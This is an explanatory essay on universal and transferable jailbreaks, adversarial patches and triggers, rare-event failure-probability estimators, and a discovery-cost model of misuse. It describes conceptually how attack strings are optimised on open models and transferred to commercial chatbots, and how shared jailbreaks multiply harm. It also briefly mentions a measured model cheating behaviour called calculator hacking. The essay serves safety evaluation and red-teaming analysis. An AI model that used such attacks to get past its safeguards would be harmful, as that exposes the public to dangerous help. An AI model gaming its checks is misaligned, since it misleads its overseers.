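# Universal transferable attacks and the limits of failure-probability estimates

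## What universal attacks and failure probabilities are

A universal attack on an AI system is a single input pattern that makes the system misbehave on most of the requests its safeguards cover. A failure probability is the chance that an input drawn at random from some stated source produces the unwanted behaviour. A system can have a very low failure probability and still be vulnerable to a universal attack. For example, a chatbot may answer a billion ordinary messages without giving dangerous help, but give that help to anyone who pastes a particular paragraph before the question. The statistics from the billion messages would still be correct, but none of those messages contained the paragraph.

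### How developers protect a chatbot

Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, some of it about weapons, poisons and break-ins, so developers add several layers of protection. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further until it declines requests such as those for help with a biological weapon. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen users' messages and the main model's output, and block whatever they flag as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes training such classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which allowed recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Monitoring is slower. Staff look for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate those users, and update the classifiers if someone has found a way past them. In a July 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also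 lists access controls among its safeguards.

A stricter classifier blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, such as questions from chemistry students. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked some requests it knew were probably harmless, leaving what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. In a layered system, it must get the request past the input classifier, make the model comply, and get the answer past the output classifier. Many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they work only for one request or a small set of tasks. A universal jailbreak, the language-model case of a universal attack, works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. Anthropic concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and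 it expects people to find universal ones eventually.

Organisations set different thresholds for "most". In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain. Anthropic set a higher bar in 2025. It gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. A jailbreak that drew detailed answers to eight of the ten would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's. In a later public demo with eight questions, four participants got all eight answers, but Anthropic judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak, which Anthropic called borderline, needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. Counts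 of universal jailbreaks from different organisations are therefore hard to compare.

Red-teaming exercises like these are authorised attempts to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. They provide information about an attack's discovery cost and exposure window, which a developer can't learn from a model's failure probability, however precise. The discovery cost is the labour, money or queries that someone needs to find a working attack for the first time. The exposure window is the time from the attack's discovery until it stops working on the deployed system.

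### Failure probability, and why sampling runs out

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the definition in its general form. The failure probability is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

Here D is the input distribution, which describes how likely different inputs are to reach the model. M is the model, so M(x) is its output on the input x. C is a test that returns 1 if the output shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. In Wu and Hilton's experiments the model always picks its most likely next word-piece, so a given input always produces the same output and only the choice of x is random. Commercial chatbots usually add some randomness to each reply, so the probability has to account for that as well.

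The obvious way to estimate a model's failure probability is to draw n inputs, run the model on each and take the share that fail. This works well if the true probability is larger than about 1/n. Below that, the share is nearly always exactly zero. Suppose a tester runs a million inputs on a model whose failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰. The chance of seeing no failures is 99.99%. If the failure probability is 10⁻²⁰, the chance is even closer to 100%, so the tester will almost certainly see the same result in both cases. A million runs without a failure only justify the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about three in a million.

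The gap between those two numbers matters for a large service. At a billion messages a day, a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ means about one failure every ten days, while 10⁻²⁰ means one in more than 200 million years. A tester would need tens of billions of runs to tell them apart by brute force. Wu and Hilton sampled on roughly this scale for very small models, with one, two and four layers, running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input distribution. This gave them reliable values for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they used to check estimation methods that need less computation.

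Their unwanted behaviour was also unusually easy to recognise, because the model printed one particular word-piece. For a real chatbot, a person or program has to decide whether an answer amounts to dangerous help, and can get it wrong. In Anthropic's 2025 demo, a Claude model did the grading, and the company later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have been graded differently on a second run. Those submissions came from people trying to break the system, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Still, even a grader with a thousandth of that error rate would make mistakes far more often than a model with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would fail.

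A failure probability depends on the input distribution D as well as the model, so one model has a separate failure probability for each distribution. If the inputs are drawn from last month's customer messages, the probability applies to customers like last month's. If they are drawn from a collection of jailbreak attempts, it is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 86% is not the chance that an ordinary user's question brings out something dangerous. Nor does a tiny failure probability on ordinary traffic show that a model is safe against attackers, though this mistake is easier to make. Wu and Hilton warn against it in their introduction, because inputs that are very rare under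 one distribution can become much more likely under another, especially if an adversary picks the second one.

### Universality, transfer and reliability

People often call an attack "powerful" when they mean that it works across requests, that it works across models, or that it works again when repeated. A sticker is a harmless example of all three. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a small printed image that image-recognition networks label as a toaster. A network classified a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence, but as a toaster with 99% confidence when the sticker was placed beside it.

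A universal attack works across different scenes. Brown and colleagues optimised the sticker over many different photographs, so it doesn't depend on the banana or the table, and a person can print it without knowing what else will be in the picture. For a chatbot, the request takes the place of the scene, so a universal attack works across different requests.

Transfer is an attack's success on a model other than the one it was found on. To test transfer, the team optimised a patch against four networks and tried it on a fifth. They also pointed a phone app from another company at a printed sticker. The attack worked on the app to some extent, but only when the sticker filled a large part of the picture.

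Reliability is how consistently an attack works when it is repeated. Photographs of the same object vary, so the team trained the sticker to work at different sizes, angles and positions. Even so, they advise readers who print it to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical. Results can also vary when the input stays the same, since a chatbot that adds randomness to its replies may refuse a message and then answer the identical message a minute later.

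An attack success rate can conflate universality (how many requests an attack works on) with reliability (how often it works on each). A jailbreak with a 30% success rate might work on every request three times in ten, independently of earlier attempts. An attacker who tries ten times would then succeed with a probability of about 97%, whatever the request. Or the jailbreak might always work on 30% of requests and never on the others, in which case retrying doesn't help with the remaining 70%. Only the first attack is universal, and only for an attacker who can keep retrying. Published averages are often consistent with either case. For example, the 4.4% from Anthropic's automated test could come from a few hundred prompts that work every time or from thousands that work occasionally.

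In computer vision, a "universal" attack is one that works across many images, as the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out. The term doesn't imply that the attack works on other models, but many universal attacks do, which is probably why people confuse universality with transferability.

### Universal attacks before chatbots

Research on these attacks began with image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. The altered pictures, called adversarial examples, were hard to tell by eye from the originals.

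Random changes had much less effect. On handwritten digits, the team added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size brought accuracy down to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture is very unlikely to find. To explain how a network could still score so well on its test set, they suggested that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that they almost never appear in the test set, yet lie very close to nearly every picture in it. They admitted that they did not know how common such inputs were. Their conjecture described the puzzle about failure probabilities years before people worried about chatbots.

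Different networks partly shared these pockets. The team trained two networks on separate halves of the same set of digits, then tested one on adversarial examples made for the other. At their original size, these examples caused 5.9% errors, against 2.4% for random noise. When the team enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. So the attacks transferred weakly at their original size and fairly well when enlarged. None of them was universal, because each was made for one picture and a new picture required a new search.

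Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, removed that limit. They looked for one faint pattern v that an attacker could add to any photograph, and they stated the goal as a probability:

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ,

where k(x) is the label the network gives to image x, μ is the distribution of natural images, δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail, and a separate condition keeps v too small to notice easily. The left-hand side is a failure probability in exactly the earlier sense, with a changed label as the failure. If v is blank, it is zero by definition. With the right v it came to between 78% and 94% on six well-known networks, measured on 50,000 photographs that had played no part in finding the pattern. The photographs themselves were as ordinary as before.

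Each pattern also fooled the other five networks, on 39% to 74% of images. Those rates are high for networks that weren't used to make the pattern, but well below the rates on the networks that were. One pattern fooled its own network on 94% of images and two others on 42%. As a defence, the team retrained the most vulnerable network on images that carried such patterns. They then searched again from scratch, and the new pattern still fooled the network on 76% of images.

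In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended universal attacks to text. They searched for short strings of words that would cause an error when placed in front of any input. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, adding a single word cut a model's accuracy from about 90% to under 1%. The team used two models to find these words, and a third model that was not used in the search lost slightly more accuracy on these pairs than the other two. On pairs of sentences that contradict each other, the best words they found lowered the models' accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Transfer was also uneven in a question-answering task, where one string worked 48% of the time on the model used to find it and 4% of the time on another.

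Wallace and colleagues also noted that finding a trigger took full access to a model's internals and a fair amount of skill, but that anyone given the trigger can use it without either. Brown and colleagues had made the same observation about their sticker, which strangers could download and print. Everyone who wants to cause a failure with an ordinary adversarial example has to search for one, whereas a universal attack only has to be found once. After that, the number of failures depends on how many people have the string and choose to use it.

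One of the 2019 triggers made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text whatever the user had written. The team found the trigger using a small version of the model, but it also worked on a larger one. GPT-2 had no refusal training. In 2023, researchers used the same kind of attack on chatbots that did. They optimised a string on openly available models and used it to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) singles out this case as a prominent transfer attack.

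## How one shared attack invalidates a frequency estimate

Random sampling can't measure very rare failures, so researchers have built estimators that can estimate smaller probabilities with the same number of runs. These work to some extent on small models. But even a perfect estimator would only give the failure probability for a particular input distribution, and one person can change that distribution overnight by posting a working attack.

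### How the estimators work

Wu and Hilton gave each of their methods about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate how often it would print a particular word-piece, then checked the estimates against their 4.3 billion random runs. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, scraps of Python code and jumbled English words. For each distribution, they tested the methods on up to 256 word-pieces, all so rare that 65,000 random runs would almost never produce them.

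Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The tester looks for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them far more often than they would naturally occur, and then corrects for having done so. If the tester makes an input a million times more common than it is under D, each failure on that input counts as a millionth of a failure. In symbols, with Q for the distribution the tester samples from,

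P(failure under D) = average of [D(x)/Q(x)] · C(M(x)), for x drawn from Q.

The formula is exact for any Q that covers all the failing inputs, but a well-chosen Q needs far fewer runs. One version (ITGIS) adjusts each token's probability separately. The other (MHIS) changes one token at a time in a complete input, so it can find combinations of tokens that cause a failure only when they appear together. MHIS did better on the larger models.

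The remaining two methods don't need a failing input. In the better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the tester runs random inputs, records the model's internal state just before it picks an output, splits each state into two parts, and combines parts from different runs. This turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would lead to the rare output. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which is only approximately true. The other method, the simplest of all, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the leading word-piece's score, and it barely beat guessing.

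To grade an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero if the estimate is right. An estimate that is ten times too low costs 6.7 and one that is ten times too high costs 1.4, so false reassurance is the more expensive mistake. On the four-layer model, the best method averaged 1.48. Giving the same answer for every word-piece, chosen as well as possible, averaged 2.62. A second error measure is easier to picture: the best method's typical (root-mean-square) error on that model works out to a factor of about five, against about fourteen for the constant answer.

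However, many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, where the scoring formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first used the true probabilities to fit a correction curve to each method's outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody could do this in practice, since the true probabilities are what the tester is trying to estimate. They scored the raw estimates with a measure that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

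Their own method, GA-AMLS, estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. The tester starts with 2,000 internal states, scores each by how close it comes to producing the rare output, and keeps the best 40%. The tester then copies the survivors with slight variations until there are 2,000 again, and repeats the process until the states produce the output. If that takes 23 rounds at 40% each, the estimate is 0.4²³, or about 7 in 10 billion.

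The table gives average losses on the four-layer model; lower is better. The last column uses nearly the same measure as the first, but without the correction curve.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, corrected estimates | Parulekar and Liu, balanced penalty | Parulekar and Liu, heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
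| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | – | 28 | 4,547 |

Without the correction, the importance-sampling methods go from best to worst. For the rarest outputs, the search often found no input that produced them, so the estimate was zero. QLD tends to overestimate, which helps it when underestimates are penalized more heavily. GA-AMLS is closer to the true value on average but sometimes far below it. Under the balanced penalty, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer model and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

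Even the ground-truth values are imprecise for the rarest events, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a standard error of about 48%. All of this evidence also comes from tiny models, random strings and single word-pieces, and Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not certified bounds on harmful behaviour under arbitrary prompts. So nobody can yet measure a commercial chatbot's failure probability at 10⁻¹². But suppose somebody could measure it exactly.

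### The arithmetic of a shared attack

Say that a service's ordinary messages come from D and that the model fails on them with probability p. Someone then publishes an attack with success rate s, and soon a share a of all messages carries it. A message picked at random is ordinary with probability 1 − a, in which case it causes a failure with probability p. With probability a it carries the attack, and then it causes a failure with probability s. The failure probability for the new traffic is therefore

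(1 − a)p + as.

Take p = 10⁻¹² and a billion messages a day. Before the attack, the service can expect 0.001 failures a day, or one in nearly three years. Now let one message in a million carry an attack that works half the time, so that a = 10⁻⁶ and s = 0.5. That is 1,000 attack messages a day, of which about 500 succeed. The other 999,999,000 messages still produce 0.001 failures between them. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real service, but the result hardly depends on the one that the estimators are meant to supply:

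| Failure probability p on ordinary traffic | Expected failures a day before the attack | Expected failures a day with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 510 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 500 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00000000001 | 500 |

A developer who improved the model from the first row to the last would have made it a trillion times less likely to fail on an ordinary message, but would have prevented only about 2% of the failures that occur once the attack is in circulation. The attack causes as many failures as all the ordinary traffic once as = p, which here means a = 2 × 10⁻¹². At a billion messages a day, that is one attack message every 500 days.

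*s* is much easier to measure than *a*. A tester who has the attack can try it repeatedly on different requests. If it rarely works, the tester can use more efficient methods. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed input. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and reweights them to match the original. Experiments on the model can't measure *a*, because it depends on how many people obtain the attack and decide to use it.

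The formula assumes that ordinary users carry on as before and that the attack keeps working. If the developer blocks the attack after a day, the service will have had about 500 failures and will return to the originally estimated rate of 0.001 a day. At that rate, 500 failures would take about 1,400 years.

### Why a correct estimate stops being useful

The original estimate could still be correct for D, which always gave the attack text some minute probability. If ordinary traffic contained the attack at a rate d, those messages alone would add ds to the failure probability, so d can be at most p/s. With the numbers above, ordinary users would type the attack by accident at most twice in a trillion messages. This limit doesn't apply to people who copy the text from a forum and send it deliberately.

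Two imaginary models show that the size of p has little to do with the danger. Wu and Hilton mention a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Anyone can estimate how often a particular code will come up, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. If a model misbehaved only on inputs with one particular code, its failure probability would be 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Suppose another model misbehaves only on a certain sentence of 26 words. If each word independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming up under D, this model's failure probability is 10⁻⁷⁸. The second model has the lower failure probability, but anyone can break it if the sentence is on a popular forum.

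The importance-sampling estimators have the same gap. Wu and Hilton adapted MHIS from the search algorithm behind the 2023 attack on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots, so a tester using it searches for failing inputs much as an attacker would. The tester then multiplies each failing input by its tiny weight D(x)/Q(x), which is correct for estimating a frequency. An attacker running the same search would keep the failing inputs without weighting them.

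### Why independence fails

The usual reason for trusting small probabilities in large populations is that independent accidents average out. Suppose 100,000 people try to find a universal jailbreak, and each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of succeeding on their own. The expected number of finders is 100,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 1. The chance that at least one person succeeds is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

If the finders keep their discoveries to themselves, a developer could reasonably plan for a handful of misusers. There will probably be at most two finders, and the chance of more than five is below one in a thousand.

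If anyone who finds a jailbreak posts it where all the others can see it, the developer in effect faces a single attacker who gets 100,000 tries. There is a 37% chance that nobody has a working jailbreak and a 63% chance that all 100,000 people do. The average number of people with one rises from 1 to about 63,000, although no individual has become any better at finding jailbreaks.

Sharing also changes how much the developer gains from better safeguards. If finding a jailbreak becomes ten times harder, so that each person's chance falls to 10⁻⁶, the probability that someone finds one drops from 63% to about 10%. That improvement disappears if the number of people trying grows from 100,000 to a million. Each additional person who tries raises the chance that everybody gets the jailbreak, whereas without sharing, a larger population would contain more finders but each person's chance of finding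 one would stay the same.

The example assumes the worst case, in which a jailbreak reaches everyone who wants one. In practice, some people who find a jailbreak don't share it, and some who want one never come across it. The jailbreak also has to be universal, because a narrow one would be of little use to 100,000 people who each have a different request.

### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

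A deployed model receives far more messages than any test contains, so a developer might try to predict the extra failures by extrapolating from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating each test query's elicitation probability instead of only recording whether the query failed. The elicitation probability is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look harmless in a test that tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

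The most dangerous queries in a deployment are those with the largest elicitation probabilities, so the team forecast how large these will get as the number of queries grows. They relied on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws in the way that the bell curve describes their average. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assumed the one called the Gumbel distribution, after converting each elicitation probability p to

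ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For the most dangerous queries, ψ should then rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The team fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending this trend gives 10⁻² for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. Evaluators can therefore use a test of 1,000 queries with no failures to anticipate failures in a deployment of 100,000.

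In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test and up to 90,000 others as the simulated deployment. Their forecast of the highest elicitation probability in the deployment was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time. When they instead predicted what fraction of queries would exceed a given danger level, they were off by a factor of about six on average, compared with factors in the thousands for the simpler method. They could check extrapolations over at most three orders of magnitude. They think the trend would extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't test that.

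To estimate failures in deployment from these probabilities, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. A shared attack violates these assumptions because it changes the distribution after the test, and because a thousand people pasting the same text aren't making a thousand independent draws.

When an attack is shared, a forecast of the worst query may still hold up reasonably well, since it is close to a forecast of whether someone will discover a working attack, but a forecast of the number of failures can be far too low. Suppose the line predicts that the most dangerous query in a million will work half the time, and somebody sends such a query. The forecast has correctly predicted that a working attack would turn up. With independent draws, a query like that appears about once per million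 messages and causes half a failure on average. If its author posts it and 1,000 people send it, it causes about 500 failures.

Even the forecast of the worst query applies only to attackers who try queries more or less at random, as the query-writing model did. A person who studies the safeguards, or runs an optimiser against them, may find an input unlike anything in the test, and a line fitted to ten test queries would not predict it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too small to capture the extreme tail and that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

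They are less worried about rare failures that turn up only through optimisation, because they argue that such a search produces false positives, failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". This is a fair criticism for accidents, and a developer who chased every such failure would waste a lot of effort. But it doesn't apply to an attack that people can copy. Once someone has found and published such an attack, its rarity in the original traffic is no reason to think it won't come up.

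### Whether a better distribution would solve the problem

A statistician could reply that all of these failures come from choosing the wrong D, because an estimate meant to describe next year's traffic should use a D that includes next year's attackers. This is logically correct. The formula (1 − a)p + as is an ordinary failure probability for a distribution that includes the attack, and anyone who knew a and s in advance could have stated it before release.

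The most thorough attempt so far to get D right uses real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those seen after release. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the eventual rate. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, for a form of cheating the team calls calculator hacking, was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce ChatGPT's working environment faithfully. If it had, changes in what users wrote would have caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5.

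Ordinary traffic seems stable enough for last season's conversations to predict next season's accidents, but the same method could easily miss an attack. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If one message in a million carried the attack from the earlier example, a sample of that size would contain on average 1.3 attack messages and 0.65 failures, and it would have about an even chance of containing no failures, while the service gave 500 dangerous answers a day. The sample also leaves out temporary chats, programmers' direct access to the models, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide have good reason to choose those options. The team still recommends traditional stress tests for rare, severe risks.

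The tester could instead give up on realistic traffic and make D broad enough to include every attack. Wu and Hilton suggest something like this for detecting a model that behaves well in training and badly once deployed. The tester would choose a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive, and then estimate whether the model ever does something catastrophic on those inputs. They note that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, or the model's behavior on random inputs would meet it by accident.

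The idea is sound as a test of whether a successful attack exists, but the estimators would have to handle extremely small probabilities. A particular string of 20 word-pieces, drawn uniformly from the 48,262 that Wu and Hilton's models use, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, while researchers have checked their methods only down to 10⁻⁹. Many variants of an attack may work, which would raise the total, but nobody knows by how much. The result also would not be a practical frequency. A failure probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under such a distribution would show that failing inputs exist, but not how often, if ever, people will send them.

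The choice of D matters even without attackers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to generate random prompts, then estimate how often the tested model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially when they changed the second model, because that changed the prompts. They describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures for comparing models, and advise against reading them as rates in real use. They add that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every distribution of the kind they construct. A developer could demand this for every possible distribution, but one such distribution contains only the attack. The demand would then amount to requiring that no attack work reliably, regardless of how often attacks occur.

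That leaves the direct approach, which is to put the future attackers into D with realistic numbers. Before release a and s are unknown, so the forecast has to average over what they might turn out to be. For small a, this gives a failure probability of about

p + E[as],

where E[as] is the expected value of the attack's share of traffic times its success rate. If there is a 63% chance that someone finds and shares the attack from the example, and a 37% chance that nobody does, the expected number of failures is about 316 a day. An insurer could use that figure to set a premium. The developer will never see a day like it, because the real number will be about 500 or almost zero.

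The 63% is hard to justify because it depends on how many people are looking for an attack and how hard one is to find. The attack's share of traffic depends on whether the finder shares it, how many people then use it, and how quickly the developer blocks it. Messages collected before the discovery contain almost no information about any of this, and a larger sample of them wouldn't help. A distribution that includes future attackers requires a model of discovery and sharing, and the resulting failure probability can be no more reliable than that model.

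## Why discovery cost can predict misuse better than frequency

A forecast of jailbreak misuse has to describe how people find attacks. Some computer-security researchers faced the same problem in the early 1990s when they tried to borrow the statistics engineers use to predict equipment failures and software bugs. They found that much of the mathematics still worked if they measured attackers' effort instead of elapsed time.

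### Effort instead of time

Reliability engineers describe a program by how long it is likely to run before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether the same approach would work for break-ins. A system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a break-in, so its running time is a poor guide to how well it would withstand an attack. Some attacks also take almost no time, such as offering a bribe, and whether a bribe works depends on how large it is.

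Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed replacing time with effort, which could include money, hours, skill and experience. A system's owner would then estimate how much effort the next break-in is likely to take, or how likely the system is to survive an attack involving a given amount of effort. The team treated the effort attackers actually spend each month separately, as a fact about the system's surroundings. A failure probability combines the effort a break-in takes and the effort attackers spend into one number.

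In the simplest version, every unit of effort has the same small chance λ of success, whatever the attacker has already tried. The chance that the system is still unbroken after a total effort e is then

exp(−λe),

and the average effort needed for a break-in is 1/λ. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks are this simple. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the success rate should fall as a search goes on. But they also learn from their failures, and from one another's, which should push it up. The two tendencies might roughly cancel out. An owner who faces a long succession of attackers, each giving up fairly soon, might also see a nearly constant rate per unit of total effort. The team regarded this as a matter for experiment. They also allowed for the possibility that a system has no weakness to find, in which case even unlimited effort wouldn't break it.

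They noticed that break-ins would often come in clusters, because many weaknesses are easy to exploit again once someone has found them. So they analysed the effort needed for the first break-in through each weakness. For a jailbreak, this effort is the discovery cost.

However, effort is hard to measure. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists the attacker's education, skill and experience among its components, along with computer time and working hours. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on measuring effort and reward. Measurements of effort are difficult to compare without a way to convert an expert's hours into a beginner's.

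### The cost to break

Different kinds of attacker effort can be compared by converting them to money. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed rating products by their cost to break, meaning the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. A product therefore rates poorly if even one attacker can break it for little money, however much everyone else would have to spend. Cryptographers had already used a similar measure when they estimated the cost of breaking a code with the cheapest hardware and the best known methods.

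Schechter suggested using rewards to measure the cost of breaking a product. If a company offers $5,000 for a way into a rival's product and somebody sells it one, the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same exploit for that price. To put a lower limit on its own product's cost to break, the company promises a reward for every new vulnerability, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone able to do it for less would have had a reason to come forward. This assumes that people with the right skills hear about the offer and care about the money, but an intelligence agency, for example, may prefer to keep a vulnerability it finds.

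Schechter also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a system that costs $1,000 to break is probably strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who is after money. He adds in a footnote that the thief must be unable to spread the cost over ten or more thefts, and this condition fails for a universal jailbreak. If finding one costs $10,000 and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $10 per user, and those who copy it from a forum pay nothing. A high discovery cost makes it less likely that anyone will find the jailbreak, but it does little to deter people once they can get a copy.

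### A simple model

Let C be the mean discovery cost of a universal jailbreak, and let B be the total amount that everyone together spends looking for one. If each dollar has the same 1/C chance of producing the discovery, the chance that B dollars produce nothing is about exp(−B/C). This is the constant-rate formula from 1993 with dollars as the unit of effort. Suppose also that the finder publishes the jailbreak, that people then make u attempts a day with it, that it works for w days and that each attempt succeeds with probability s. The expected number of successful misuses is

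[1 − exp(−B/C)] · u · w · s.

For illustration, take B = $50,000, u = 200, w = 10 and s = 0.5. A published jailbreak then leads to 1,000 successes, and the discovery cost determines how likely that is:

| Mean discovery cost C | Chance that someone finds a jailbreak | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | nearly 100% | 1,000 |
| $10,000 | 99.3% | 993 |
| $50,000 | 63% | 632 |
| $1 million | 4.9% | 49 |
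| $10 million | 0.5% | 5 |

These inputs don't come from a real service, but the table shows that better safeguards reduce misuse unevenly. Raising the discovery cost from $100 to $10,000 prevents less than 1% of the misuse, because the searchers can still easily afford it. Raising it to $1 million prevents about 95% of what remains. Once C is well above B, expected misuse is roughly proportional to 1/C. The figure of five successes is an average over a 99.5% chance of none and a 0.5% chance of about 1,000.

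The formula doesn't include the failure probability on ordinary traffic. Two models could both fail on one ordinary message in a trillion and still have discovery costs of $100 and $10 million. Judged by frequency, they would be equally safe, but the formula predicts 200 times as much misuse of the model with the $100 discovery cost.

The effort needed for a jailbreak distinguishes models that can all be broken. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, even though the attacks had become much harder. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

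This model of misuse replaces an unknown input distribution with B and u, which are also unknown. That is a serious problem for predicting the number of misuses next year. B also depends on C, since some people will stop looking, or never start, if they expect the search to cost more than the jailbreak is worth to them. But comparing two AI models requires less information. If both attract the same attackers and both are expensive to break, B and u cancel out, and the AI model that costs ten times as much to break should suffer about a tenth of the misuse. A tenfold difference in failure probability on ordinary traffic doesn't support the same conclusion.

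FAR.AI expects attackers who fail against one model to try others, and argues that overall security depends on the weakest frontier model they can reach. A developer that raises its own discovery cost may therefore send some attackers to a competitor. Misuse of its own model would then fall by more than the formula predicts, but total misuse would fall by less.

### When a search finds nothing

Developers can estimate C from red-teaming. If testers find several universal jailbreaks, developers can divide the total hours or dollars spent by the number found. Testers may find none against the best-protected models. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming against its newest classifiers hadn't produced a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

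A fruitless search still puts a limit on the discovery rate. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in n hours is exp(−λn). This equals 5% when

λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.

If the rate were above 3/n, a search of n attempts would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons: if a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, its risk could still be as high as 3/n.

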